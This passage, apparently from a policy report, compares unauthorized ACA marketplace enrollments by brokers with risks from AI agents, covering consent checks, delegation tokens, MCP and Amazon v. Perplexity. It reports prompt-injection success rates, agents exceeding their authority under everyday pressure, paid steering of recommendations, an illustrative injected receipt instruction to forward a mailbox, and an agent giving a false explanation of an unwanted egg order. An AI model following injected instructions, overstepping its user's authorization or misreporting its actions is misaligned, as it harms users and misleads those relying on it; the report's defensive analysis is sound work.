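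Gray Swan later assembled 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions into a benchmark. It estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts will succeed, so its results are higher than single-attempt rates. OpenAI reports 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports 2.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, and no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software.

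An agent that resists attacks in a browser may not resist them in other settings. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested handwritten attacks on two somewhat older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of 140 multi-step browser attacks worked, although with that few trials the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6 percent. But on a coding benchmark, handwritten attacks on the same models succeeded up to 100 percent of the time. Saban attributes the difference to developers concentrating on browser defenses because attackers target browsers so heavily. This is a concern for products such as Dots, which can connect to thousands of apps.

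Injection attacks that rarely succeed can still leave many victims, because an attacker can put a single message on a page that thousands of AI agents will read. A broker making unauthorized enrollments had to enter each customer's details separately. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of injection attempts by an automated attacker. If 1,000 AI agents each encountered one such attack and the same rate held, about two would follow it.

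AI agents may exceed their authority more often because of ordinary circumstances than because of attackers. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks, with a malicious instruction in one version and an everyday pressure in the other. The agents exceeded their authority in 17.6 percent of runs with the malicious instruction and 23.5 percent with the everyday pressure. A company could therefore defend its AI agent well against prompt injection and still leave users exposed to many unauthorized actions.

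### A dishonest person operating the AI agent

An AI agent can also follow its operator's instructions exactly while the operator defrauds someone else. This most closely resembles the broker cases, with the agent doing the work of a brokerage's sales staff. A dishonest broker with a list of names could have the agent complete the applications, or call the marketplace with an AI-generated voice, posing as the customer.

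People already impersonate consumers on calls to the marketplace. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Obamacare enrollment fraud?*, a Florida broker says a marketplace representative who was helping to restore a client's coverage told him he often heard brokers pretending to be the consumer, sometimes faking the voice of the opposite sex. An AI-generated voice could make this more convincing and much cheaper to repeat. But as of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly documented case of an AI agent or AI caller making an unauthorized marketplace enrollment.

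Unlike a web form, an AI agent can refuse a request that looks fraudulent. Anthropic tests whether its models will help with malicious computer use, and says Claude Opus 5 matched or outperformed its predecessor across the company's safety tests for AI agents. It reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to requests for help with fraud.

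These refusals depend on the request looking suspicious. A broker's assistant might legitimately fill in 50 enrollment forms in a day, but someone working through a stolen list could make the same request. Unless the AI agent can contact the 50 people, it has only the broker's word that they agreed. The marketplace was in the same position when it relied on attestations.

### A vendor paid by sellers

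The company that runs an AI agent could take payment from the businesses the agent buys from, much like a broker's commission. Users might find this harder to notice than ordinary advertising. People can scroll past a sponsored search result, as *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out, but a conversation may have no visible boundary between advertising and advice.

Salvi and colleagues tested the effect on human buyers in two experiments with a total of 2,012 participants. They selected eBooks at random to be "sponsored" and had an AI system promote them in conversation. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), participants chose the sponsored books substantially more often than when the books appeared in ordinary search results. The researchers also measured whether participants would rather keep their book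 or have a dollar, and found no significant drop in how many kept the book. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an AI system can change what people buy, but much weaker evidence that the buyers were worse off.

Users can sometimes undo the steering themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in 12 models and found that a short, 30-token user request removed the effect in every one. It notes that this kind of remedy does not cover harmful sponsored products. Users must also suspect a problem before they make the request, and many people want an AI agent so that they can stop supervising their shopping.

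Sellers may be able to influence an AI agent without paying its vendor. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites experiments by Allouah and colleagues in which AI shopping agents penalized products labeled "Sponsored" but favored products that the platform endorsed. A platform could exploit this by endorsing whatever earns it the most. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites research in which specially written web pages led publicly available AI search assistants to promote one seller's products and discredit competing ones.

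Examples of paid steering in real products are still scarce. *Generative AI Advertising* mentions sponsored follow-up questions from the AI search company Perplexity, which has reportedly phased them out. The concern rests mainly on experiments and on the incentives vendors would have.

If an AI agent followed its vendor's instructions to favor a seller, the vendor would have deliberately created the conflict of interest, so the agent would not be a confused deputy in the usual sense. As in the Lloyd and Strong case, asking the user for confirmation would help little, because the user might readily approve a product without knowing why the agent recommended it.

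### Differences between brokers and AI agents

AI agents can work much faster than brokers. In a few hours, software might submit a month's worth of the broker changes alleged in the TrueCoverage lawsuit, if the account service accepted them. This speed also gives the account holder less time to step in, as Yue discovered.

A broker who cheats risks losing a license and a career, and sometimes going to prison. These threats cannot deter an AI agent, so deterrence has to target the company that runs the agent or the person who uses it. Developers do have an advantage over regulators, because they can correct a model and change the behavior of every AI agent that runs on it, whereas CMS had to supervise each broker separately.

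The same dependence on one model could produce correlated errors. A broker who misunderstands a form affects only their own clients, but a popular model that misreads a redesigned checkout page might make the same unwanted purchase for many users on the same day.

There is little direct evidence that different AI agents make the same mistakes about what users have authorized. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, cites research on "choice homogeneity," the tendency of AI shopping agents to pick the same products, but picking the same products doesn't mean they misjudge authorization in the same way. Gray Swan published 95 attacks that worked against a model called Qwen but did not transfer to any closed-source model, so at least some weaknesses do not extend to every company's models.

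AI agents can also leave fuller records than brokers, whose conversations with customers may leave the marketplace with only a ticked box. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system for purchases by AI agents, creates records that can show what information each participant received. But according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), such records do not solve the problem of a purchase the user never approved.

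An AI agent had 72 eggs delivered to the house of its user, an investor named Matt Smith. Landymore reported that the agent could identify the purchase, four cartons of 18, but found no note explaining why it had added them. The agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of Smith's shopping list. Smith replied that his list had no line for eggs.

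## Who can log in and open a record

CMS checks for a state license, a registration and a personal login before a broker can use the search form that leads to customer records on the federal marketplace. These checks mostly worked as CMS designed them, but dishonest brokers still got into strangers' records.

### License, registration and login

CMS uses each broker's National Producer Number to check that the broker has an active license and active permission to sell health insurance. GAO reports that CMS also checks every two weeks whether brokers are licensed in the states where they have enrolled people. CMS writes to brokers who appear to be unlicensed in those states and ends their registration if they can't confirm a license. These brokers' customers keep their plans, since they may still be eligible for coverage.

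CMS publishes a list of registered brokers and updates it as often as daily. Marketplace call center staff consult the list when a broker calls, and EDE platforms must check a broker's number against the license database before giving the broker access.

Registered brokers log in with an account on CMS's Enterprise Portal, using a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code texted to their phone. This multi-factor authentication keeps out a thief who has only the password. Each broker may have only one account and may not share it or use it on two devices at once.

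### Signs of shared logins

Multi-factor authentication does little to stop brokers who want to share their accounts, because they can pass the code to a colleague. CMS has reminded brokers that the ban on sharing covers these codes as well as passwords.

CMS and the contractor that helps it investigate brokers found accounts that had run 600 to 1,000 person searches in a single day and accounts that had submitted more than 800 enrollments a day. CMS treats such figures as possible signs of a shared login.

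One person probably could not do that much work by hand. The lawsuit against TrueCoverage alleges that its staff learned to complete an enrollment within ten minutes. At ten minutes each, one person working eight hours without breaks would finish 48, so 800 would take about 17 people. Software that filled in the forms could also explain the numbers. In either case, the customers may or may not have agreed, since a busy call center could break the login rules while enrolling willing people.

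In March 2024, CMS required EDE platforms to ensure that a user's details on their site match the broker's CMS login, which should make it harder to work under someone else's credentials. Platforms must also make each broker log in again through CMS every 12 hours, instead of every 30 days. A broker who lends out an account now has to pass on a new code every working day.

CMS officials told GAO that the number of login sessions by individual brokers then fell considerably, including among the heavy users CMS had already flagged. The officials took this as a sign that brokers were sharing logins less. That is plausible, but GAO's report gives no figures for the drop, and the number of sessions measures sharing only indirectly.

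The changes also could not stop registered brokers from misusing their own logins, because a broker with a list of names did not need to borrow anyone else's account.

### What a name and a birth date could open

CMS tells brokers to use the person search to check whether a customer already has a marketplace enrollment, so that they don't create a second one. But any registered broker who entered a name and date of birth and attested to having the customer's consent could open the full record, even if another broker had handled the enrollment.

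That record contained the household's contact details, employment, income and partial Social Security numbers, which could help a dishonest broker get past other checks. For example, the marketplace call center confirmed callers' identities using information such as name, address and date of birth. A broker who had found the person through the search already knew the name and birth date, and could read the address in the record.

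CMS forbade searching without consent. Its *Compliance Notice for Agents and Brokers* tells brokers to confirm consent themselves, even if a company selling leads has already obtained it. It also asks brokers to report colleagues who search without permission. But a broker would rarely know that someone else had looked up a client until the client's plan or broker of record changed.

CMS also monitors accounts with many unsuccessful searches. This might catch someone guessing birth dates, but a broker with an accurate list would rarely have a search fail. Five of the 14 organizations GAO interviewed were worried about how easily brokers could get consumer information this way.

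Only the customer could reliably tell CMS whether they wanted that broker's help, so stricter licensing or more frequent logins would not have solved this problem.

The search also showed brokers far more than they needed to avoid a duplicate enrollment, which is mainly whether one exists. California's marketplace has no person search. It automatically warns of a possible duplicate before the application is submitted. Two organizations suggested that CMS require a Social Security number for a search or show less information in the results. Requiring the number would stop brokers who had only a name and birth date, but not those who had bought or stolen fuller records. Showing less would limit the damage in both cases.

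In its response to GAO's July 2026 report, HHS said it planned to let only the broker of record open an existing customer's full application through an EDE platform. This would keep nearly all registered brokers out of any given record. But anyone who became broker of record without permission would also gain access to the application, so the protection depends on how well CMS controls changes of broker. The restriction also would not protect people with no marketplace record, whom a dishonest broker could still try to enroll.

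### AI agents that log in as their users

Brokers had their own logins, but when an AI agent uses its user's login, its activity appears under a valid customer account. The company that runs the website may not realize that software is using the account.

The Educated Guesswork blog post *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains how a site can treat an AI agent's clicks as the user's. After the user logs in, the browser keeps a cookie, a small piece of data that it sends back to the site with later requests. If the agent works in the same browser session, its requests carry the same cookie.

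The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, says that people commonly share their own logins with AI agents. In the NIST blog post *Back to the Future*, two of the agency's specialists warn that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for a transaction. If a customer disputes a bank transfer that an AI agent made with her login, the bank's records may show only that she logged in and sent the money. It could then be hard for her to prove that she did not send it herself, and for the bank to tell an AI agent's mistake from a false claim.

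NIST's specialists argue that an AI agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the person or system operating it. A bank could then record that a particular AI agent made a transfer for a customer. It could also set different rules for the agent and the customer, perhaps letting the agent read balances but requiring the customer to send money herself.

Access tokens already do part of this, because they identify the company making the request. But an ordinary token works for anyone who holds it, including a stranger who finds it in a log file. A newer technique, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a secret key and requires the software to prove it holds that key, so a thief would need both the token and the key.

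### What a website would need to verify

South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe what a website should be able to verify when an AI agent arrives. They call the arrangement "authenticated delegation," and it has three conditions:

1. The visitor is an AI agent.
2. It is acting for a specific human user.
3. It has the permissions it needs for the specific actions it takes.

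In the paper's design, the user creates a digital authorization for one AI agent, and the website checks that the authorization is genuine. The paper notes that this need not differ much from how people already let a calendar app read their appointments, but it calls for more care with AI agents because they are more capable and act more independently. The conditions apply whether the agent runs on the user's own computer or on a company's servers, since it can cause harm either way.

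Applying the same conditions to brokers instead of AI agents helps show the gap in the marketplace's checks. CMS had good evidence of who the broker was, but it relied on the broker's word for the other conditions.

| Method of access | Who is acting? | Did the account holder authorize this delegate? | What may the delegate do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker using the person search | The broker, shown by a personal login | The broker attests to it | Whatever the broker says the customer agreed to |
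| AI agent in the user's logged-in browser | Appears to be the user | The site sees only the user's login | Usually anything the user can do |
| AI agent with an access token | A known company's software | Yes, the user approved it with the account service | Anything within the token's scope |
| Authenticated delegation | A verified AI agent | Yes, with proof the site can check | The actions in the user's authorization |

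Proof of delegation would mainly stop a delegate from acting for people who never authorized it, which the person search did not prevent. Even complete proof would not stop an AI agent from misreading its instructions or following injected ones.

*Provable Authority* (2026) describes later work in this area, including a proposal by South and colleagues to build on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind access tokens, and OpenID Connect, a related standard for confirming identity. Payment companies are developing their own systems, including Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants verify the identity of AI agents. *Provable Authority* itself proposes that an organization look up an AI agent's authority in the same record it uses for human delegates. The organization would then need more than the delegate's own claim, which was enough in the person search.

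### NIST's work on standards

NIST is considering a project to show how existing identity standards could work for AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) describes its possible scope. The project would cover how systems can tell AI agents from people, how to link an agent to a specific user, and how to record what the agent does.

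Much of the paper consists of questions for the public, some of them basic. For example, NIST asked whether an AI agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how an agent can prove that it has authority for a particular action. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

The project would start with AI agents inside organizations, where an employer can control both the AI agent and the systems it uses. It would leave out external AI agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. A customer's AI agent is roughly in that category for a shop, because the shop did not choose it and can't configure it. NIST says later stages could cover AI agents for individuals.

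Consumer standards are therefore at an early stage. NIST's blog post mentions that FIDO, a standards body for online login, is exploring credentials for AI agents that would be tied to their users. The post also makes a practical point, which is that people will keep sharing passwords unless the safer method is just as easy. On its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NIST center responsible for the work says it has published a summary of the responses and is still accepting comments. (The page uses "SI," for "super intelligence," where the original paper had "AI.")

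### Amazon v. Perplexity

Standards bodies are working on how AI agents could identify themselves, while Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in court over whether agents must do so. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in AI agent called the Assistant, which can buy things on Amazon through a user's own account when asked. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

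Browsers send websites a short line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the browser. Comet sends the same string as Google Chrome. Amazon's complaint, which Educated Guesswork quotes, says that Comet's AI agent therefore "covertly poses as a human customer." Amazon argues that it needs to know when an AI agent is in a customer's account so it can protect the customer, for example from criminals who hijack the agent to steal data. It also says that Comet interferes with Amazon's personalized shopping experience.

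Perplexity argues that an AI agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*. The company compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout. It also said Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of a law that Congress meant for digital breaking and entering, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Amazon replied that the Assistant does much more than a traditional browser, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper.

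Comet's use of Chrome's user-agent string is weaker evidence of deception than it may seem. Educated Guesswork points out that some websites disable features for browsers they don't recognize, so new browsers often imitate established ones. Chrome's own string includes "Mozilla" and "Safari" for this reason. Comet has the same reason to look like Chrome, but that doesn't explain why Perplexity couldn't add a separate signal for when the Assistant takes over.

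Amazon also has commercial reasons to want AI agents to identify themselves, because it could then exclude them. Sellers pay Amazon to display their products prominently, and an AI agent can ignore those placements. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. Educated Guesswork, whose writer used to work at Mozilla, openly favors users' control over websites' control, but Amazon does have a conflict of interest.

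Experience with the marketplace partly supports Amazon's safety argument. Because brokers had their own logins, CMS could notice that one account was submitting 800 enrollments a day and trace it to a registered broker. A shop that can't tell AI agents from customers would have more trouble spotting such patterns. But an AI agent that identified itself could still act against its user's wishes, just as registered brokers enrolled people without their consent.

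In March 2026, a federal district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and required the company to destroy data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order and then threw it out on August 4.

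The appeal depended on the meaning of "access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains how the court understood the technology. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. On that evidence, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

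The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon and the Assistant was "a tool, not a person." Perplexity was therefore unlikely to have broken the federal law or a similar California one. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

The court limited its ruling to these laws and the evidence before it, and did not decide whether AI agents must identify themselves. It noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. This could shift the legal risk to customers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users.

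The ruling may not protect every kind of AI agent either. Each of OpenAI's Dots has its own cloud computer, so the machine contacting the shop may be outside the user's home. A court might still regard the user as the person accessing the site, but the technical argument that helped Perplexity would be weaker.

On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin reported that Amazon was now relying on contract law instead of hacking law (*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

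The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's AI agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, but Amazon could evidently recognize it, since people who sent Muse to shop there saw a popup about "an unauthorized AI agent." Amazon also said that Muse appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use stored passwords without seeing them.

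Those shoppers had authorized Muse, but Amazon had not. By contrast, brokers who misused the person search had CMS's approval but not the customers' permission.

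## Platforms and subcontractors between the person and the account

CMS decides in advance which companies may connect to the federal marketplace, whereas Amazon blocked Muse after its launch. Approving a new EDE platform can take a year or more. Once CMS approves a platform, thousands of brokers may work through it.

### How CMS approves a platform

The current rules are in CMS's *Health Insurance Exchange Guidelines* (2026). An insurer or a "web-broker" (a business that runs a website connected to the marketplace) must build its platform and then hire independent auditors to examine it.

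A business audit checks that the platform handles applications correctly. The auditor enters test cases and confirms that each produces the eligibility result CMS expects. A privacy and security audit includes trying to break into a copy of the platform and confirming that it blocks connections from outside the United States. CMS reviews the results and often sends them back several times.

Auditors must have no conflicts of interest, but the platform company chooses its own auditor and is responsible for the auditor's work. After approval, the company needs a new security assessment every year and must fix any serious weaknesses by September 30, before open enrollment.

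CMS also controls changes to the software between audits. A company must ask CMS before adding a function or connecting another system, and it may need a further audit. It must also keep a test version that matches the live site for CMS to inspect.

### What a platform sends to the marketplace

A platform communicates with the marketplace through software requests to do things such as search for a person, submit an application or enroll someone in a plan. When a broker uses the platform, each request carries the broker's CMS user ID and a token from the CMS login system. The marketplace rejects requests in which the user ID doesn't match the broker's CMS account.

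Requests also carry a Partner ID, which identifies the company they came through. Insurers and brokerages can put their own brand on a platform that another company hosts, so several companies may share one platform. Each needs its own Partner ID so that CMS can suspend one without cutting off the rest. These insurers and brokerages may let brokers use the platform, but they can't supply it to another company that needs a Partner ID.

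Individual brokers don't get Partner IDs or sign the platform agreement, and the platform company is responsible for making sure they follow the rules. A brokerage that copies customer data from the platform into its own database generally needs its own security audit.

CMS also forbids companies from automating these requests without advance approval. For example, a platform may not import all of a broker's clients at once, so the broker has to search for each one manually. A platform that wanted an AI agent to work through a client list would therefore need permission from CMS.

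None of these identifiers is evidence that the customer wanted the request. HHS told GAO in 2026 that it was preparing to make platforms collect a confirmation from the customer.

### The suspension of Benefitalign and TrueCoverage

Benefitalign ran one of the oldest platforms. According to Benefitalign and TrueCoverage's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), it handled at least 1.2 million applications during open enrollment for 2024, making it the second-largest channel for marketplace enrollments.

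TrueCoverage, the brokerage in the Florida racketeering lawsuit, used Benefitalign's platform to enroll its own customers. Speridian Global Holdings owned both companies. TrueCoverage also offered the platform free to other brokers under the name Inshura, so an outside broker's request could go through Inshura and Benefitalign before it reached the marketplace.

In July 2024, CMS received an allegation that Speridian's technical staff overseas could see marketplace customers' personal information, although the platform agreements prohibited access from abroad. At 6:37 p.m. on August 8, CMS sent a two-sentence email suspending the companies because of "potential anomalous activity," and the platforms lost their connection that evening. The companies say this left more than 5,000 brokers and agencies unable to use them for marketplace business.

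The companies sued on August 28, and CMS explained the suspensions in a letter on September 2. According to KFF Health News' *ACA Enrollment Platforms Suspended Over Alleged Foreign Access to Consumer Data* (2024), CMS suspected that people in India could access marketplace data. It also had "reasonable suspicion" that the companies were involved in enrolling people or changing their coverage without consent, and it announced an audit. These were still allegations, some from the Florida lawsuit.

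The companies denied wrongdoing. They argued that CMS had no evidence of a violation and was treating ordinary practices, such as having software developers overseas, as suspicious. They also warned that the suspension would hurt brokers and customers who had done nothing wrong. KFF Health News noted that brokers could switch to other platforms and customers could still use HealthCare.gov, but the companies said switching was expensive for brokers whose systems were closely tied to one platform.

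Judge James Boasberg declined to lift the suspension on September 30. He explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2024) that CMS may suspend a platform over circumstances that pose an "unacceptable risk" to the marketplace, without proving that anyone has compromised the platform. CMS had offered enough evidence of such a risk, including access logs showing three unexpected internet addresses outside the United States.

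The judge decided only that the companies were unlikely to win their case, not whether they had enrolled anyone without consent. The low standard of proof let CMS act before it finished investigating, but it also meant thousands of brokers lost a service over suspicions an audit might not confirm.

### What the audit found

CMS sent the companies its audit findings in May 2025, considered their reply, and issued its *Notice of Final Determination of Noncompliance* that November.

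| Subject | What CMS found | What the companies replied |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Benefitalign emailed personal information through a service that sometimes routed it via the United Kingdom. CMS also traced Speridian email servers to India. | The emails were encrypted, and the other servers were in the United States. |
| Location | The platform accepted connections through virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide where a person is. | The agreements prohibited only actual foreign connections. |
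| System changes | Benefitalign separated two linked systems during the audit without approval, which made some records inaccessible. | It had moved software unrelated to the marketplace, to make its logs easier to analyze. |
| Advertising | TrueCoverage relied on misleading offers of cash cards. | It had not produced or approved the advertisements. |
| Consent | 95 percent of the recorded sales calls did not capture every required element of consent. | It had trained its brokers properly, though a few may not have followed the training. |

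CMS prohibits sending customer data overseas even if it is encrypted, so the email finding did not depend on anyone abroad having read the messages. CMS also held TrueCoverage responsible for advertising by the companies that supplied its leads, whether or not TrueCoverage had seen the ads.

The consent finding came from a sample of 285 recordings. A call could fail the test even if the customer wanted the plan, so the result does not mean 95 percent of these customers were enrolled against their will. But in nearly half of the calls CMS reviewed, the customer began by asking about cash cards, which suggests that many had not called to buy insurance.

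CMS also accused the companies of tampering with evidence. An employee had opened an activity log in a text editor, and the program crashed, leaving a temporary file. Someone had also added ".change" to the end of the log's name. The companies pointed out that this was one file among 33,000. CMS replied that it had noticed this file only because of the crash and could not tell whether anyone had altered the others.

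CMS asked for the virtual machine the employee had used, but Benefitalign said it had deleted the machine under its security policy. The evidence shows that someone had the opportunity to change the log, but it is less clear that anyone did. CMS calls the log "possibly modified" in one passage and treats the alteration as a fact elsewhere.

CMS barred the companies from new marketplace agreements through plan year 2030. Their old agreements had already expired, so CMS did not need to terminate them. The companies could request reconsideration within 30 days.

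The companies had violated rules before. In 2018, CMS penalized TrueCoverage for knowingly submitting incorrect Social Security numbers. In 2023, Speridian employees tried to reach a marketplace testing system from India, and CMS closed that case after Benefitalign promised to comply in the future. The 2024 investigation began with an outside allegation. Regular audits are useful, but a marketplace also needs a way for people to report what auditors miss.

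CMS wrote that it is "not equipped to provide individual oversight to agents and brokers" and relies on companies such as Benefitalign to supervise them. But Benefitalign and TrueCoverage shared some managers, and two people controlled 86 percent of the votes in their parent company. Benefitalign's owners would have lost money if it had stopped TrueCoverage from making improper sales.

### How authority passes between AI agents

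An AI agent may also rely on several companies to complete a task. The vendor that runs it may use another company's connector, software that links the agent to an account service such as an email provider. The agent may hand part of the work to a sub-agent, a separate AI agent with a narrower job. The user may know only the vendor's name.

The simplest approach is to give each platform and subcontractor the same access token. But then each can do everything the user allowed the original AI agent to do, and the account service may be unable to identify which one made a request.

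OAuth token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 8693 in January 2020, is an alternative. Software sends its current token to an authorization server, which issues tokens, and requests a different one. The request can specify where the new token should work, what it should permit and who will use it.

The new token can identify both the account holder and the delegate. RFC 8693 calls this "delegation," as opposed to "impersonation," in which the service cannot distinguish the delegate from the account holder.

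Token exchange can reduce authority at each step, but RFC 8693 does not require it to. The authorization server's policy determines how much the new token permits. The old and new tokens are also largely independent, so canceling the original does not necessarily cancel the ones that came from it.

### A chain with three links

Suppose a user asks her AI agent to add up what she paid a plumber this year. The agent gives the job to a sub-agent that specializes in receipts, and the sub-agent uses a connector to search her email. This example assumes that one authorization server issues all the tokens and can enforce very specific limits, which many real email providers may not support.

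1. The user approves access, and the AI agent receives token A. It lasts an hour and permits reading all her mail and sending messages.
2. The AI agent exchanges token A for token B, which it gives to the sub-agent. Token B lasts ten minutes, works only at the connector and permits reading only the receipts folder.
3. The sub-agent sends token B to the connector with its request. The connector exchanges it for token C, which lasts two minutes, works only at the email provider and permits reading only the plumber's receipts.

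| Link | Plumber's receipts | Other receipts | Rest of the mailbox | Sending mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent, with token A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sub-agent, with token B | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Connector, with token C | Yes | No | No | No |

A dishonest connector could use token B to request the other receipts, but the server should refuse to provide anything outside that folder.

If one of the receipts contains a prompt injection with instructions to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the sub-agent can't carry them out even if it tries. It only has the narrower token, which doesn't let it read the rest of the mailbox or send messages.

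But the sub-agent also reports its results to the main AI agent, which still has token A. If the report repeats the malicious instruction and the AI agent follows it, the email provider will accept the request. Making token A read-only from the start would have been safer, since adding up receipts never required sending mail.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The November 25, 2025 version bases its authorization rules on OAuth. Software that requests a token must name the connector the token is for, and the connector must reject tokens issued for any other service.

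MCP also bars a connector from passing the token it receives to another service. In the plumber example, the connector could not forward token B to the email provider and would need a separate token. Forwarding tokens could make the provider's logs misleading about who sent a request. It could also let someone with a stolen token use the connector to get around the provider's security checks.

The rule does not ensure that the separate token is narrow. MCP does not require token exchange, so a connector might instead ask the user to log in to her email provider and approve access directly. The connector could hold a token for her entire mailbox even if the sub-agent had permission to see only receipts. The email provider would accept the connector's request for any message, so the user would depend on the connector to enforce the sub-agent's limit.

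CMS depended on Benefitalign in much the same way to control what brokers did through its connection.

MCP's authorization rules also don't cover every connector. Authorization is optional under the protocol, and a connector running on the user's own computer normally gets its credentials from local settings instead of through OAuth.

### Problems with longer chains

The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, concluded in its October 2025 paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that existing standards can handle fairly simple cases, in which an AI agent works within one organization's systems while the user is present. These standards are less adequate when an agent keeps working after the user has left, or delegates to other agents across several companies.

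An authorization server at one company does not automatically trust a token from another. The IETF's OAuth working group has been developing a method in which one company's server issues a signed statement that the other company's server accepts in exchange for its own token. The two companies must already have agreed to trust each other, which may suit businesses with a contract but helps less when a consumer's AI agent tries to use a service it has just found.

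Companies in the middle of a chain are also hard to hold to account. A token issued under RFC 8693 can list earlier delegates, but the service receiving it must base its decision only on the current delegate and the token's main contents, such as the account holder and scope. In the plumber example, the email provider could see that a sub-agent it distrusted had been involved, but under the standard it could not refuse the connector's request for that reason. CMS has more control over the companies it approves, because it can suspend a single Partner ID.

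Better standards would not settle how much authority each link in the chain should get. In the plumber example, the AI agent decides what the sub-agent needs, and it may request too much authority because a broader token makes the task less likely to fail.

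## How the marketplace checked that a consumer had consented

A platform can pass every CMS audit and still send the marketplace a plan change that the customer never wanted. For years, CMS mostly relied on brokers to report whether customers had agreed, and brokers earned a commission when they reported that a customer had.

CMS has added stronger checks since 2024. They differ in who produces the proof of consent and whether anyone reviews it before the broker acts.

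| Method | Who produces the proof | Who checks it, and when | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The broker | Nobody | The broker claimed to have consent |
| Consent and application review records | The broker, using a signature, recording or written reply | CMS, if it later asks to see them | Someone agreed to the recorded terms |
| Three-way call | The person on the phone | A call center worker, before the change goes through | Someone who knew the consumer's details agreed |
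| Authorization request, since October 2026 | Whoever answers the message | The EDE platform, before the broker can proceed | That person let a particular broker in |

### Attestation

Four of the 14 organizations GAO interviewed said that brokers on EDE platforms generally only attest to having the customer's consent. CMS did not contact the customer to confirm it.

An attestation does little to prevent abuse, but it may help CMS punish a broker later, since a broker who ticked the box falsely can't easily claim to have misunderstood the rule.

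### Records that brokers keep

Federal standards of conduct for marketplace brokers (45 CFR 155.220(j)) also require a broker to document, in written or recorded form, the customer's consent and, separately, the customer's review of the application.

The consent record names the consumer and the broker, and gives the date and the consent's scope, purpose and duration. It must also include a way to withdraw consent. The review record shows that the consumer confirmed the eligibility application was accurate before the broker submitted it. Both require the consumer to do something that leaves a trace, such as signing a form, replying to a message or agreeing on a recorded call. The broker keeps the records for at least ten years and must produce them if CMS asks.

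The review record matters because many of the frauds depended on a false income, which a consumer may notice when she reads her application. But the rule does not require either record to include the plan she chose.

Two organizations told GAO that brokers can easily forge these documents. For example, a broker could open an email account in a client's name and use it to reply to his own message. A recorded call is harder to fake, but it helps detect fraud only if someone listens to it.

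CMS asks for consent records only in certain circumstances, such as an investigation, and by then the broker may have collected months of commissions. The records can still be useful evidence. TrueCoverage had recorded its sales calls, so CMS could show that they lacked required elements of consent.

Brokers have been able to write their own consent forms, but CMS is due to require standard ones from plan year 2028. Standard wording should reduce missing elements and could make large numbers of records easier to review. It would not make signatures harder to forge, and if brokers keep collecting and storing the forms themselves, CMS will still learn about a false form only when it asks for it.

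### Three-way calls

In July 2024, CMS began requiring a three-way phone call between the broker, the consumer and a marketplace call center worker for some changes that brokers had previously made alone. *Marketplace Mismanagement*, a timeline by the national brokers' association NABIP, notes that brokers had publicly complained that April about failures in the system.

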